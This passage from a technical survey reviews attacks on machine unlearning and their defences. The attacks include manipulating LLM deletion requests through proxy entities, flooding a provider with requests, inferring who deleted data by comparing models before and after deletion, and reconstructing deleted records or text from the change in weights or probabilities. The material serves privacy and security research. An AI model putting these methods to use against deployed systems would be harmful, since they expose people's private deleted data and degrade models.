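The evidence for superposition as the cause is good but incomplete. In a sample of proxies and targets, the average cosine similarity was almost 1 when the model was given each name alone. When the names appeared in questions, it was 0.26, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The random requests contained as many names as the attack requests, but the researchers did not match how thoroughly the model forgot them. Some of the gap between the two may therefore exist because the chosen proxies were easier to forget.

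A provider cannot avoid the problem just by unlearning more gently. In a test on LLaMA, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the targets' scores by only 0.066, but it lowered the proxies' scores by only 0.033. Eight passes lowered the targets' scores by 0.855 and the proxies' by 0.800.

The proposed defence starts with a list of entities that the provider wants to protect. Before each deletion, the provider uses the same overlap test to find which of them are at risk. After the deletion, it trains the model to recover these entities while continuing gradient ascent on the requested names. Recovery could also bring back the requested names, so the provider removes the part of the recovery gradient that would do this:

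g = g_V − max(0, ⟨g_V, g_U⟩ / ‖g_U‖²) g_U

Here g_V is the gradient for restoring the protected entities, and g_U is the gradient for restoring the requested ones. Another term pushes the overlapping representations apart.

In the LLaMA test on demographic groups, the defence raised the targets' score after gradient ascent from 0.281 to 0.781, close to the original 0.850, while the proxies' score rose only from 0.382 to 0.460. On general facts with NPO, however, it raised the proxies' score from 0.294 to 0.585, reversing more than half of the drop from the original 0.830. The defence also protects only what the provider thought to list.

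### Wearing a model down with many requests

Deletion requests that are harmless on their own can still ruin a model if the provider updates it after each one. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its threat model. The attacker sends a rapid stream of requests, much like a denial-of-service attack on a website. The attack is untargeted and aims to make the model worse for everyone.

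Xu and colleagues tested repeated unlearning on five open models, though they did not stage such an attack. They generated 600 texts containing invented personal details, imitation copyrighted material and harmful content, and had each model process up to 300 unlearning requests in sequence. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The retained knowledge score measures how closely the model matches one trained only on the texts to be kept, with 1 as a perfect match. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

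| Unlearning method | Retained knowledge, 60 requests | Retained knowledge, 300 requests | MMLU, 300 requests | GSM8K, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained only on texts to be kept) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 0.01 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with a penalty for changing other outputs | 0.68 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
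| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.88 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

Larger models may last longer, but plain gradient ascent still destroyed the retained knowledge of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 within 180 requests.

One cause is that similar requests repeatedly push the weights in the same direction. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned five sets of TOFU questions in sequence. Each deletion made the model partly forget material that only later requests covered. The model also lost more of its general usefulness than when it unlearned each set separately to the same degree. An attacker would therefore probably do more damage with closely related requests than with varied ones.

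Even a few large deletion requests can damage a language model. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep after four successive deletions of news articles. Adding a training term that separates forgotten from retained material reduced this loss to 3.0%, but a weaker setting of the same term increased it to 87.2%.

Xu and colleagues' method filters out passages that repeat earlier requests, uses gentler algorithms for requests to which the model is more sensitive, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers. The choice of algorithm mattered most, as the GSM8K score was 14.1% without it and 55.7% without the filter. These requests were not designed to do damage, so the filter might matter more against an attacker who deliberately sends a large number of them.

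Providers can also process requests in batches. *ICCU* (2026) treats this as normal, on the grounds that updating a model after every request is impractical. Batching would replace hundreds of updates with a few larger ones. A provider that periodically retrains from scratch avoids accumulated damage, because each new model doesn't inherit the earlier updates.

### How realistic the requests are

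Large chatbot companies mostly handle deletion requests by controlling what their models output, so these requests would probably not change the models' weights. The attacks are more relevant to a smaller company that fine-tunes an open model on customers' data and promises to unlearn that data on request.

Ren and colleagues' attack needs the least preparation, but it works only if the provider unlearns text exactly as users submit it. Chen and colleagues' attack on unaltered records passes a membership check, but the attacker needs the model's weights, everyone's training records and the right to delete whichever ones score highest. A contributor who supplied a large share of the data might come close to meeting these requirements, but most people could delete only a handful of records.

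The proxy attack looks like ordinary use of the service, but the attacker must be entitled to have the proxies removed. Privacy law gives people rights over their own data, whereas the experiments let one attacker choose from up to 100,000 entities. For demographic groups on LLaMA, the average drop rose from 0.117 with one proxy per target to 0.417 with sixteen. A firm that handles removal requests for many clients would have more proxies to choose from than an individual. An attacker who floods the service with requests also needs many eligible ones, and identity checks would slow this down.

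### Letting the provider build the forget set

Providers can stop using requesters' text altogether. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, the requester supplies only a name or a short description. The provider asks its own model about that name ten times and notes which other names come up repeatedly. It then asks further questions about these associations, builds a network from the answers, and turns the links into training questions. For Taylor Swift, one question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. The provider also writes questions about related people whom the model should still know.

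On a benchmark about famous people, Llama-2-7b-chat initially scored 0.678 on questions about the people to be forgotten. After NPO, it scored 0.330 when the forget set was built internally and 0.369 when the set consisted of questions GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia. But building the set internally did not prevent collateral damage. The score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.690 to 0.404, and the score on general trivia fell from 0.406 to 0.166.

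It can also miss facts. For TOFU's invented authors, the method failed to recover details such as gender and parents' occupations. Gradient ascent reduced the probability of correct answers from 0.995 to 0.149 with this forget set and to 0.035 with the benchmark's own. The provider needs about 880 queries per famous person on average, although it can reuse the results.

*Confess What You Know* takes a similar approach. It asks the model five times what it knows about a name, then splits the answers into individual facts. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) covers whole subjects, generating textbook-style forget sets from the subject's name alone. These sets work as well as or better than those curated by experts.

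Building the forget set this way blocks the attack with "please" and the added-token version of Chen and colleagues' attack, because the attacker's text never enters the update. It should also weaken their attack on unaltered records, since the provider no longer unlearns the exact records the attacker selected, but nobody has tested this. A contributor might still influence the forget set by planting text about a name before training, because the model could repeat that text when the provider asks about the name. Attackers could also still flood the provider with requests, because names are easy to submit in bulk. The proxy attack needs only names, so the provider would still have to check what else each deletion damages.

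## Privacy attack: finding out whose data were deleted

A privacy attacker can wait for an honest person to delete a record and watch how the model changes, whereas the attacks described so far all need somebody to send in harmful data or requests. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to study this risk. Its attacker has a copy of one record and wants to know whether the provider trained on it and later deleted it. The answer alone can do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

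In ordinary membership inference, the attacker queries one model, but in Chen and colleagues' version, the attacker queries the model before and after the deletion and compares the outputs. The attacker needs only black-box access, though the outputs must include confidence scores.

### Why a perfect deletion can leak

Suppose a clinic's model sorts patients into low, medium and high risk. The clinic deletes Anna's record and retrains from scratch. Ben's record was never in the data. In this invented example, the attacker queries both models about both people and gets these confidence scores:

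| Record | Before (low, medium, high) | After (low, medium, high) | Change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, deleted | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.15 | +0.10, −0.15, +0.05 | 0.19 |
| Ben, never in the data | 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.26, 0.64, 0.10 | +0.01, −0.01, 0.00 | 0.01 |

Only the change in the model's confidence reveals that Anna's data were deleted. Before the deletion, its confidence was about the same for both patients, so an ordinary attack would struggle to tell them apart. The answers from after the deletion don't help much either, because a confidence of 0.55 is not unusual.

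The retrained model M(R) would be the same whether or not Anna had ever been a patient, so an attacker can learn nothing about her from it alone. The original model M(D) contains a trace of her record, mixed with those of thousands of others. Comparing the two models cancels most of what they share and leaves her contribution. Exact unlearning cannot prevent this, because the leak comes from an answer from the original model that the provider gave before anyone asked for a deletion.

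### Learning to recognise a deletion

The attacker does not know in advance how much an answer should change when the provider deletes a record. They find out by practising on shadow models:

1. The attacker takes data similar to the provider's and sets a fifth of them aside.
2. They train a shadow model on records from the rest.
3. They delete one record, retrain, and save both models' confidence scores for it. Repeating this with other records gives a set of "deleted" examples.
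4. They query the same pairs of models about the records they set aside, which gives an equal number of "never in the data" examples.
5. They train a classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two kinds apart, and apply it to the provider's answers.

Chen and colleagues normally used 20 shadow models with 100 deletions each, but their attack worked about as well with five shadow models or with far fewer deletions per model.

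They tried five ways of presenting the two answers to the classifier. The attacker can join the two lists of scores end to end, subtract one from the other, or reduce the difference to a single distance, as in the last column of the example. The first two methods also have a sorted version, which puts the class that the original model scored highest first and uses the same order for the second model. Sorting helped, probably because the classifier can then learn one pattern instead of a separate one for each class. Subtraction worked best on models that generalise well. Joining worked best on overfitted models, which are much more accurate on their training data than on new data. High confidence from such a model is already a sign that a record was in its training data.

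### How well the attack works

In the main experiments, the provider deleted one record and retrained from scratch. The table compares the attack with ordinary membership inference for some of the models tested. The score is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data, so random guessing scores 0.5. Adult contains census records, Accident contains traffic accident records, and Insta-NY contains Instagram check-ins in New York.

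| Data and model | Accuracy on training / test data | Ordinary attack | Before-and-after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 85.3% / 83.4% | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, neural network | 76.7% / 76.3% | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Accident, decision tree | 72.2% / 70.1% | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 50.8% / 43.9% | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Insta-NY, neural network | 73.8% / 48.3% | 0.553 | 0.619 |
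| MNIST, small convolutional network | 95.4% / 95.1% | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97.5% / 59.2% | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.2% / 47.7% | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Good generalisation is the usual protection against membership inference, but it did not protect the decision trees. Yet the attack did little better than guessing on two neural networks that also generalised well. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result on MNIST to low overfitting, but that cannot be the whole reason, since the attack worked on the decision tree for Adult, which also barely overfitted. Training noise may explain the difference. Retraining a neural network from a new random start changes its outputs for every record, which can hide the effect of one deletion, whereas logistic regression gives nearly the same result each time. The target models were also trained on only 5,000 records each,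 and one record would normally have much less effect on a model trained on millions.

The tests used equal numbers of deleted records and outsiders, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be for an attacker with a long list of candidates. If ten of 10,000 candidates had deleted their data, an attack that catches 90% of deletions and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag nine people correctly and 999 wrongly. The attack is therefore better suited to confirming a suspicion about one person than to searching a large group for people who deleted their data.

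Imperfect knowledge weakened the attack only slightly. An attacker with shadow models trained on New York check-ins scored 0.931 against a decision tree for Los Angeles, compared with 0.944 against one for New York. Deleting several records at once weakened the attack more, because each deletion helps to hide the others. For logistic regression on Insta-NY, the score fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the provider deleted ten records (0.2% of the data) together. The score also fell when the attacker missed some of the model versions between two queries. SISA weakened the attack too, because only one of its constituent models changes and the others dilute the difference.

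### Exposing people who did not ask for deletion

Cohen and colleagues' salary example showed that a deletion can reveal someone else's data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in ordinary image classifiers. They trained 200,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded how often a strong membership inference attack was right about each image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly odd or mislabelled, and repeated the experiment on the remaining 45,000.

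They set the attack to wrongly flag only one outsider in 10,000. Before the removal, it recognised 1.5% of all the training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 safer ones. The removal raised the share of those 45,000 that it recognised to 0.6%, about six times as high, even though the attacker saw only the new models.

Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of unusual records exposes another. An unusual image is harder to single out when the dataset contains even more unusual ones. Removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset did not cause the effect. The effect is also local. For the ten images it exposed most, excluding those with duplicates, removing just 25 well-chosen images increased exposure more than half as much as removing all 5,000 unusual ones.

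An attacker could exploit this by choosing deletions that expose a particular person. They would need the right to delete those records and a way to work out which ones to delete. Carlini and colleagues needed a huge number of trained models to identify such records. Honest people could also expose someone by accident, because those most at risk have the most reason to have their data deleted.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, looked at retained records as a whole. Their attack sorts records into three groups: deleted, retained and never in the data. It uses the model's confidence in the correct label before the deletion, p, and after it, p′, and gives the classifier two numbers:

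(p − p′, p + p′)

A large difference suggests that a record was deleted, while a small difference with a large sum suggests that it was retained, since models tend to be more confident about data they trained on. When the provider retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the attack put 80% of records in the right group on CIFAR-100, 93% on TinyImageNet and 59% on CINIC-10, another image dataset. Guessing would get a third right. The attack was usually more accurate against exact unlearning than against approximate methods, which leave some of the deleted records' influence behind and so change the model's answers less.

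Fu and colleagues also report that an ordinary attack recognised 82.0% of retained CIFAR-100 images before the deletion and 92.7% after it (another table in the paper gives 90.7%). Their own attack recognised 95.7%. They suggest that a model with less data to fit can fit the remaining data more closely. But these percentages measure only the share of retained images that the attack flagged, so an attack that flagged every image would score 100%. The result is also hard to reconcile with Carlini and colleagues' finding that random removals have almost no effect, because the forget sets that Fu and colleagues describe are random too. The accuracy across all three groups is better evidence, because wrongly flagged images lower it.

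Chen and colleagues found a smaller risk to people whose records were retained. When the provider deleted one record, their before-and-after attack recognised retained records with an AUC below 0.6, though still slightly better than ordinary membership inference. *The Privacy Onion Effect* therefore provides the strongest evidence that deletion harms people whose records remain, mainly those with unusual records similar to the deleted ones.

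Larger deletions weakened Chen and colleagues' before-and-after attack. They strengthened Fu and colleagues' before-and-after attack, perhaps because a large deletion changes a neural network's answers enough to stand out from the training noise. A provider therefore cannot assume that deleting data in batches always improves privacy.

### When the old model is gone

A before-and-after attack requires access to the model from before the deletion. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, argue that attackers normally lack this access because providers usually overwrite the old model with the new one.

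Overwriting a model does not erase the answers it has already given, though. An attacker can query the model about a list of people, save the results and repeat the queries later. The first results must be saved before the deletion, unless the old model's weights were published, in which case anyone who kept a copy can query it at any time. In the example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Bob's provider opens its first model to public queries before it publishes the unlearned weights, so anyone who saved the first model's answers could compare the two. Fu and colleagues add that the commercial platforms DataRobot and H2O.ai keep track of model versions, but outsiders cannot necessarily query the old ones.

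Zheng and colleagues also show that an attacker who can access only the new model can detect that the provider has deleted a whole class. For each class, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it to maximise the model's confidence that the image belongs to that class. The resulting images look meaningless to people, but the model classifies them with high confidence if the class has not been deleted. If the confidence stays unusually low, the provider has probably deleted that class. An attacker with the model's weights uses gradients to adjust the noise, while a black-box attacker uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful images.

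When the provider deleted one class out of ten, the attack with access to the weights judged about 98.5% of classes correctly, averaged over four datasets and five unlearning methods. The black-box version judged 77.8% correctly, which is worse than the 90% it would get by answering "not deleted" for every class. Zheng and colleagues instead compare both figures with a guessing rate of 50%. When the provider deleted three classes, the black-box version scored 75.9%, slightly above the 70% it would get by answering "not deleted" every time.

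This attack identifies a class, not an individual's record. But in a face recognition system, each person may be a separate class, so the attack could reveal who asked for their data to be deleted. For single records in larger classes, saved answers and old copies of the weights remain the main concern.

### Requests that react to the model

A deleted record can also leak without anyone seeing the old model. Chourasia and Shah (2022) point out in *Forget Unlearning* that people often decide to delete their data because of what a model reveals. If the model exposes one member of a small group, others in the group may delete their data too, and their absence is then evidence about the first person.

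Chourasia and Shah illustrate this with a model whose only output is the sum of its data. The data are either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and the attacker wants to know whether the middle record is −1 or 1. The attacker never sees the first sum or the deletion requests, but knows how people react to that sum. If it is negative, everyone with a negative number has their record deleted, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does.

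| Data | First sum | Who leaves | Sum after perfect retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The record is gone in both cases, but an attacker can still identify it from the final sum because retraining did not remove its effect on other people's decisions. This shows that even M(R) is safe on its own only if the choice of R did not depend on the deleted record. The example is artificial, though, and real attackers would rarely know exactly how people will react.

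Chourasia and Shah exclude before-and-after comparisons from their threat model. They argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover such attacks, which rely on information published before the deletion request. That may be a reasonable limit on a provider's legal duty, but it does not protect the person whose record the comparison reveals.

Deletion requests that depend on the model's outputs can also break a guarantee of exact unlearning. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows this for SISA, which keeps the same random shards throughout. Suppose every record appears twice, there are three shards, and each constituent model memorises its own shard. The vote is correct whenever the two copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. An attacker deletes every record that the system classifies correctly. Each remaining pair is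 in a single shard, so two of the three models never trained on it and the system gets every remaining record wrong. Retraining from scratch would shuffle the remaining data into new shards and get about two thirds right.

SISA ran as designed, but the result no longer had the same distribution as a retrained model, because the deletions depended on the old division into shards and SISA kept that division. Gupta and colleagues also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, in a setting where the constituent models could be inspected. They guessed each record's shard by finding the model most confident about it, deleted the records from half the shards, and found statistical evidence that SISA's guarantee had failed on all three datasets.

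Gupta and colleagues propose using differential privacy to hide the random choices, for example by adding noise to the vote. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the provider has to retrain fully when the budget runs out. They admit that the constants in their theorems make the guarantee too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. In the experiments, modest noise during training defeated their attack, although it was too little for the theorems to apply.

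Chourasia and Shah consider this remedy insufficient, because it hides the algorithm's random choices but not the records. They require differential privacy for everyone still in the data. If an algorithm protects deleted records to level a when requests are fixed in advance, and protects the remaining records to level b, then the level for requests that react to p earlier releases is

a + p × b

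where smaller numbers mean stronger protection. The guarantee therefore weakens with every release that requesters can see. Chourasia and Shah also rule out secret saved computations that still depend on deleted records, because these could leak a little with each new model until an observer has pieced the record together. Despite such results, *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* notes that definitions which ignore reactions to the model are still popular.

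### Defences and what they cost

A provider can make a model's outputs before and after a deletion harder to compare by revealing less of them. Publishing only the highest confidence score gave little protection for logistic regression on Insta-NY, lowering the AUC of Chen and colleagues' attack from 0.976 to 0.947. Publishing only the predicted label lowered it to 0.546, because deleting one record rarely changes the label.

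Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues that can get around this defence and needs only labels. The attacker makes small changes to the target record and compares how the original and unlearned models label the altered versions. This can reveal a shift that the unaltered record would not show, but it takes a lot of computation.

Temperature scaling smooths the confidence scores instead of hiding them. A neural network first computes a raw score z for each class, and the provider divides these by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

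pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, so changes between models look smaller. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does accuracy. In the same test, this smoothing reduced the AUC to between 0.61 and 0.65. The protection may be fragile, since an attacker who knows T can undo the scaling by raising each probability to the power T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Rounding the scores would make that harder.

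Fu and colleagues measured how well three defences protected against the attack and how much they reduced accuracy. One of them, dropout, randomly switches off part of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The table covers two small models, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and the language model Pythia-70m, which rates the sentiment of film reviews. The attack columns give the percentage of records that the attack put in the right group, where guessing would score about 33%.

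| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | Film reviews, attack | Film reviews, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 | 73.7 | 46.3 |
| Labels only | 53.3 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 46.3 |
| Dropout | 43.9 | 63.2 | 49.7 | 42.1 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 34.1 | 31.2 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 27.8 |

Hiding the scores did not reduce accuracy, but it protected much less here than in Chen and colleagues' tests. These models labelled nearly all their training data correctly but were right much less often about new data, so a correct label suggested that a record had been in the training data. Fu and colleagues prefer dropout as a compromise, though the attack still does much better than guessing against models that use it.

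Differential privacy reduced the attack to roughly the level of guessing, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. The strength of the protection is set by the parameter ε. If two datasets differ in a single record, the probability of any outcome can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. This bound also limits before-and-after attacks when a provider retrains from scratch. If deletion requests do not depend on the model, only the first model depends on the deleted record, so seeing the second as well does not loosen the bound.

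A large ε, however, guarantees very little. Chen and colleagues' attack was close to guessing at both ε = 0.7 and ε = 4.64, but the limit on the factor is about 2 at the first setting and more than 100 at the second. A much better attack could therefore still succeed at the second setting. Chen and colleagues do not report how much accuracy their model lost at either setting.

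## Privacy attack: reconstructing the deleted record

Unlike membership inference, a reconstruction attack recovers the contents of a record the attacker has never seen. In the simplest case, a provider publishes the exact sum of its data before and after a deletion, and the difference between the two sums is the deleted record. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed that linear regression can leak almost as much, even if the provider retrains from scratch.

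### Recovering a record from a linear model

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of features x. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, which gives xᵀw. Training finds the weights w with the smallest sum of squared errors, and at that minimum the gradient is zero. Let A be the sum of xxᵀ over the retain set and b the sum of xy. The new weights w′, from after the deletion, then satisfy

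A w′ = b

The old weights w came from data that also included the deleted record (x, y), so they satisfy

(A + xxᵀ) w = b + xy

Replacing b with A w′ and rearranging gives

A (w − w′) = x (y − xᵀw)

The bracket on the right is a single number, the old model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the weights by A therefore gives the deleted record scaled by that error.

Suppose A has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the new weights are (1, 1), and the deleted record is x = (1, 2) with y = 6.

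1. Since b = A w′, b is (2, 1).
2. The old weights solve 3w₁ + 2w₂ = 8 and 2w₁ + 5w₂ = 13, so w = (14/11, 23/11).
3. The difference w − w′ is (3/11, 12/11).
4. Multiplying it by A gives (6/11, 12/11), which points along (1, 2).

The old model predicted 60/11 for this record, so its error was 6/11, which is the scaling factor in the last step. The attacker does not know this factor, but most linear models include a feature that equals 1 for every record. If that is the first feature here, the attacker divides by 6/11 and gets (1, 2). The attacker then adds the error to the old model's prediction and gets y = 6.

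An outsider cannot see A, because it depends on the private training data. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records drawn from the same population. Only the proportions of A matter for recovering x, so the attacker does not need to know how many records the provider has. But the estimate must be good. Using the weight change alone would give the record (1, 4), and an estimate with 1.8 in place of 2 would give (1, 2.22).

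The attack assumes access to both sets of weights, but for linear regression, ordinary queries may be enough. If the model accepts any input and returns an exact prediction, an attacker can work out all its weights with one more query than it has features. The attacker can do this before anyone requests a deletion, without guessing whose record to ask about.

### Other losses and fixed embeddings

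Other kinds of model have no exact formula, so the attacker runs Koh and Liang's influence-function estimate in reverse. That estimate predicts how removing a record z changes the weights θ. Multiplying it by nH, where n is the number of training records and H the Hessian, gives

∇L(z; θ) ≈ n H (θ(without z) − θ)

The attacker estimates H from public data and obtains the gradient of the deleted record. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this gradient is again a multiple of x. With several classes, it also reveals the label, because only the correct class's constant term has a negative gradient.

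The attack also works on models that train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, a common way to adapt a pretrained model. The fixed network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that the final layer uses as features. The attacker recovers the deleted record's embedding, then searches for an input with a similar embedding.

Bertran and colleagues split each dataset into private and public parts, deleted private records one at a time and fully retrained the model after each deletion. On income data from the American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas, they recovered the deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models. A strong membership inference attack on a single such model did little better than guessing, so the model appeared safe before any deletion.

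Reconstruction was less exact for two linear classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines, but many recovered records were still very similar to the originals. On support vector machines with a random embedding, the attack did about as well as a much simpler method that picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

The attack also recovered recognisable images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the classifiers it targeted were far simpler than modern ones, and the best of them labelled only 50.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

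### Reading a deep network's weight change as a gradient

For deep networks, *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does not use the Hessian and instead treats the weight change as an approximate gradient, an attack it calls unlearning inversion. The attacker runs a cloud server that hosts a company's model, and has both sets of weights because the company uploads the original weights θ and later the unlearned weights θ′.

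The approximate unlearning method in their tests adds a multiple of the deleted record's gradient to the weights. The weight change therefore points in the direction of that gradient, although the attacker does not know the multiple. The attacker starts with a trial image v and adjusts its pixels to minimise

−cos( ∇L(v; θ), θ′ − θ ) + a TV(v)

The cosine compares only directions, so the unknown multiple does not matter. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Including it favours smooth images over noise, and the weight a sets how much it counts. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the image's class, but an attacker could also try every class or recover the label along with the image.

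Each model was trained on 80% of a dataset and fine-tuned on the rest, and one image was then deleted from the fine-tuning data. After approximate unlearning, the attack recovered recognisable objects from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, as well as chest X-rays and numerical credit records.

Exact unlearning here meant repeating the fine-tuning without the deleted image. The images recovered afterwards were mostly unclear, probably because of training noise, but the attack recovered some recognisable ones when the fine-tuning set contained only eight images. In that test, the average squared error was 0.233 after exact unlearning and 0.246 after approximate unlearning, so retraining gave no clear advantage. However, few providers would fine-tune on so little data.

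Many approximate methods also train on the retain set, which mixes other gradients into the weight change. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, developed a way to filter these out. The attacker has some examples from the same distribution as the training data and computes the gradients of those examples under the original and unlearned models. Gradient directions that stay prominent after unlearning probably come from retained data, so the attacker removes them from the weight change. The attacker then keeps only directions that were prominent in the original model and inverts what is left.

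In a test on ImageNet with the unlearning method NegGrad+, the reconstructions were rough. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 10.74 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of nearly 30% of the full brightness range. The test also favoured the attacker, because the update used only five retained images.

An ordinary user who can only query the model can recover less, but may still learn the deleted data's class. In another test by Hu and colleagues, the attacker creates ten artificial images per class that the original model classifies with near certainty. After the deletion, the attacker looks for the class whose confidence dropped most. The next table shows how often this method identified the right class on STL-10, where each of the ten classes had about 50 private images.

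| Share of the class deleted | Approximate unlearning | Exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

These percentages come from one trial per class, so each trial counts for ten percentage points.

### Extracting deleted text after exact unlearning

Retraining offers less protection for language models. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, consider an attacker who has the beginning of a deleted passage, such as a patient's name and date of birth, and wants the rest. The attacker can obtain both models' next-token probabilities.

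The attack treats the old model as if it were the retrained model after some extra training on the deleted text. If p is a token's probability under the old model and p′ its probability under the retrained one, the attacker estimates its probability q in the deleted text by

log q = log p′ + s (log p − log p′)

up to a constant. The number s is greater than 1 and exaggerates the difference between the models. With s = 2, q is proportional to p²/p′. In this invented example, the attacker wants to complete a patient's diagnosis:

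| Next word | Old model, p | Retrained model, p′ | p²/p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| psoriasis | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both models give "flu" the highest probability, but "psoriasis" scores highest in the comparison because it became much less likely when the provider removed the record. The attacker adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats. They ignore tokens that were extremely unlikely under the old model, because a nonsensical token can score highly if its tiny probability fell by a large factor.

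Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on several datasets, including synthetic medical records. To delete 10% of the data, they went back to each pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the other 90%. The table shows the percentage of deleted passages for which the attacker recovered the whole missing part.

| Data and model | Retrained model only | Old model only | Both models |
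|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented authors, Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Medical records | 0.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

Deletion protected the text well when an attacker had only the retrained model. When the attacker had also kept the old model, deletion exposed more of the text than no deletion would have, although much of it could already be extracted from the old model alone. Having both models helped the attacker less when the old model had trained on the data for more epochs and had memorised more of it.

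Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker without a copy of the old model could use probabilities saved from an earlier extraction attempt. This seems harder than they suggest. Once the comparison picks a different word than the old model did, the attacker needs the old model's probabilities for a text they never tried. The attacker would therefore have to save probabilities for many alternative continuations in advance, which makes the attack most realistic for open models.

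The attack gained less from approximate unlearning than from retraining. For Phi-1.5 on the invented authors, it recovered 7.3% of passages after gradient ascent and 8.0% after NPO, compared with 12.0% after retraining and 7.0% with the old model alone. The approximate methods had damaged the model in general, so the differences between the old and new models revealed less about the deleted text. For images, by contrast, approximate updates leaked more.

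*TRACE* (October 2026) describes an attack that does not need the beginning of the passage. It assumes access to the model's weights before and after approximate unlearning. The attacker compares the two models' token embeddings to find a small set of words that may have been in the deleted text, then builds sentences from these words step by step, scoring each partial sentence and keeping only the best ones.

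### Deleting several records at once

A provider can make reconstruction harder by processing deletions in batches. For linear regression, if the provider deletes several records together, the same derivation gives

A (w − w′) = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + ...

where each r is the old model's error on that record. The attacker gets one mixture instead of separate records. If two records have errors of 1 and −1, the result is the difference between them, and even the constant feature cancels out.

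*Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) proves a more general version for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It shows that many different batches of deleted data are consistent with the same old and new weights. Batching deletions protects the data less if the attacker gets more than the weights. For example, a provider might store the sum of all feature vectors for each class. If it deletes a single record, only one of these sums changes, which reveals the record's class and features.

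Deleting records in batches also weakens the attack on deep networks, but does not fully prevent it. When the provider deleted 128 CIFAR-10 images together, Hu and colleagues still showed five recovered images with recognisable content. In language models, the size of the forget set made little difference to Wu and colleagues' attack, probably because the attacker knows the beginning of a passage, which is enough to distinguish it from the rest of the batch.

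### Defences and their effect on accuracy

Adding random noise to the weights as a defence can damage the model more than it weakens the attack. In *UnlearnShield*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this defence against unlearning inversion on CIFAR-10. They measured the similarity between deleted and recovered images with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images.

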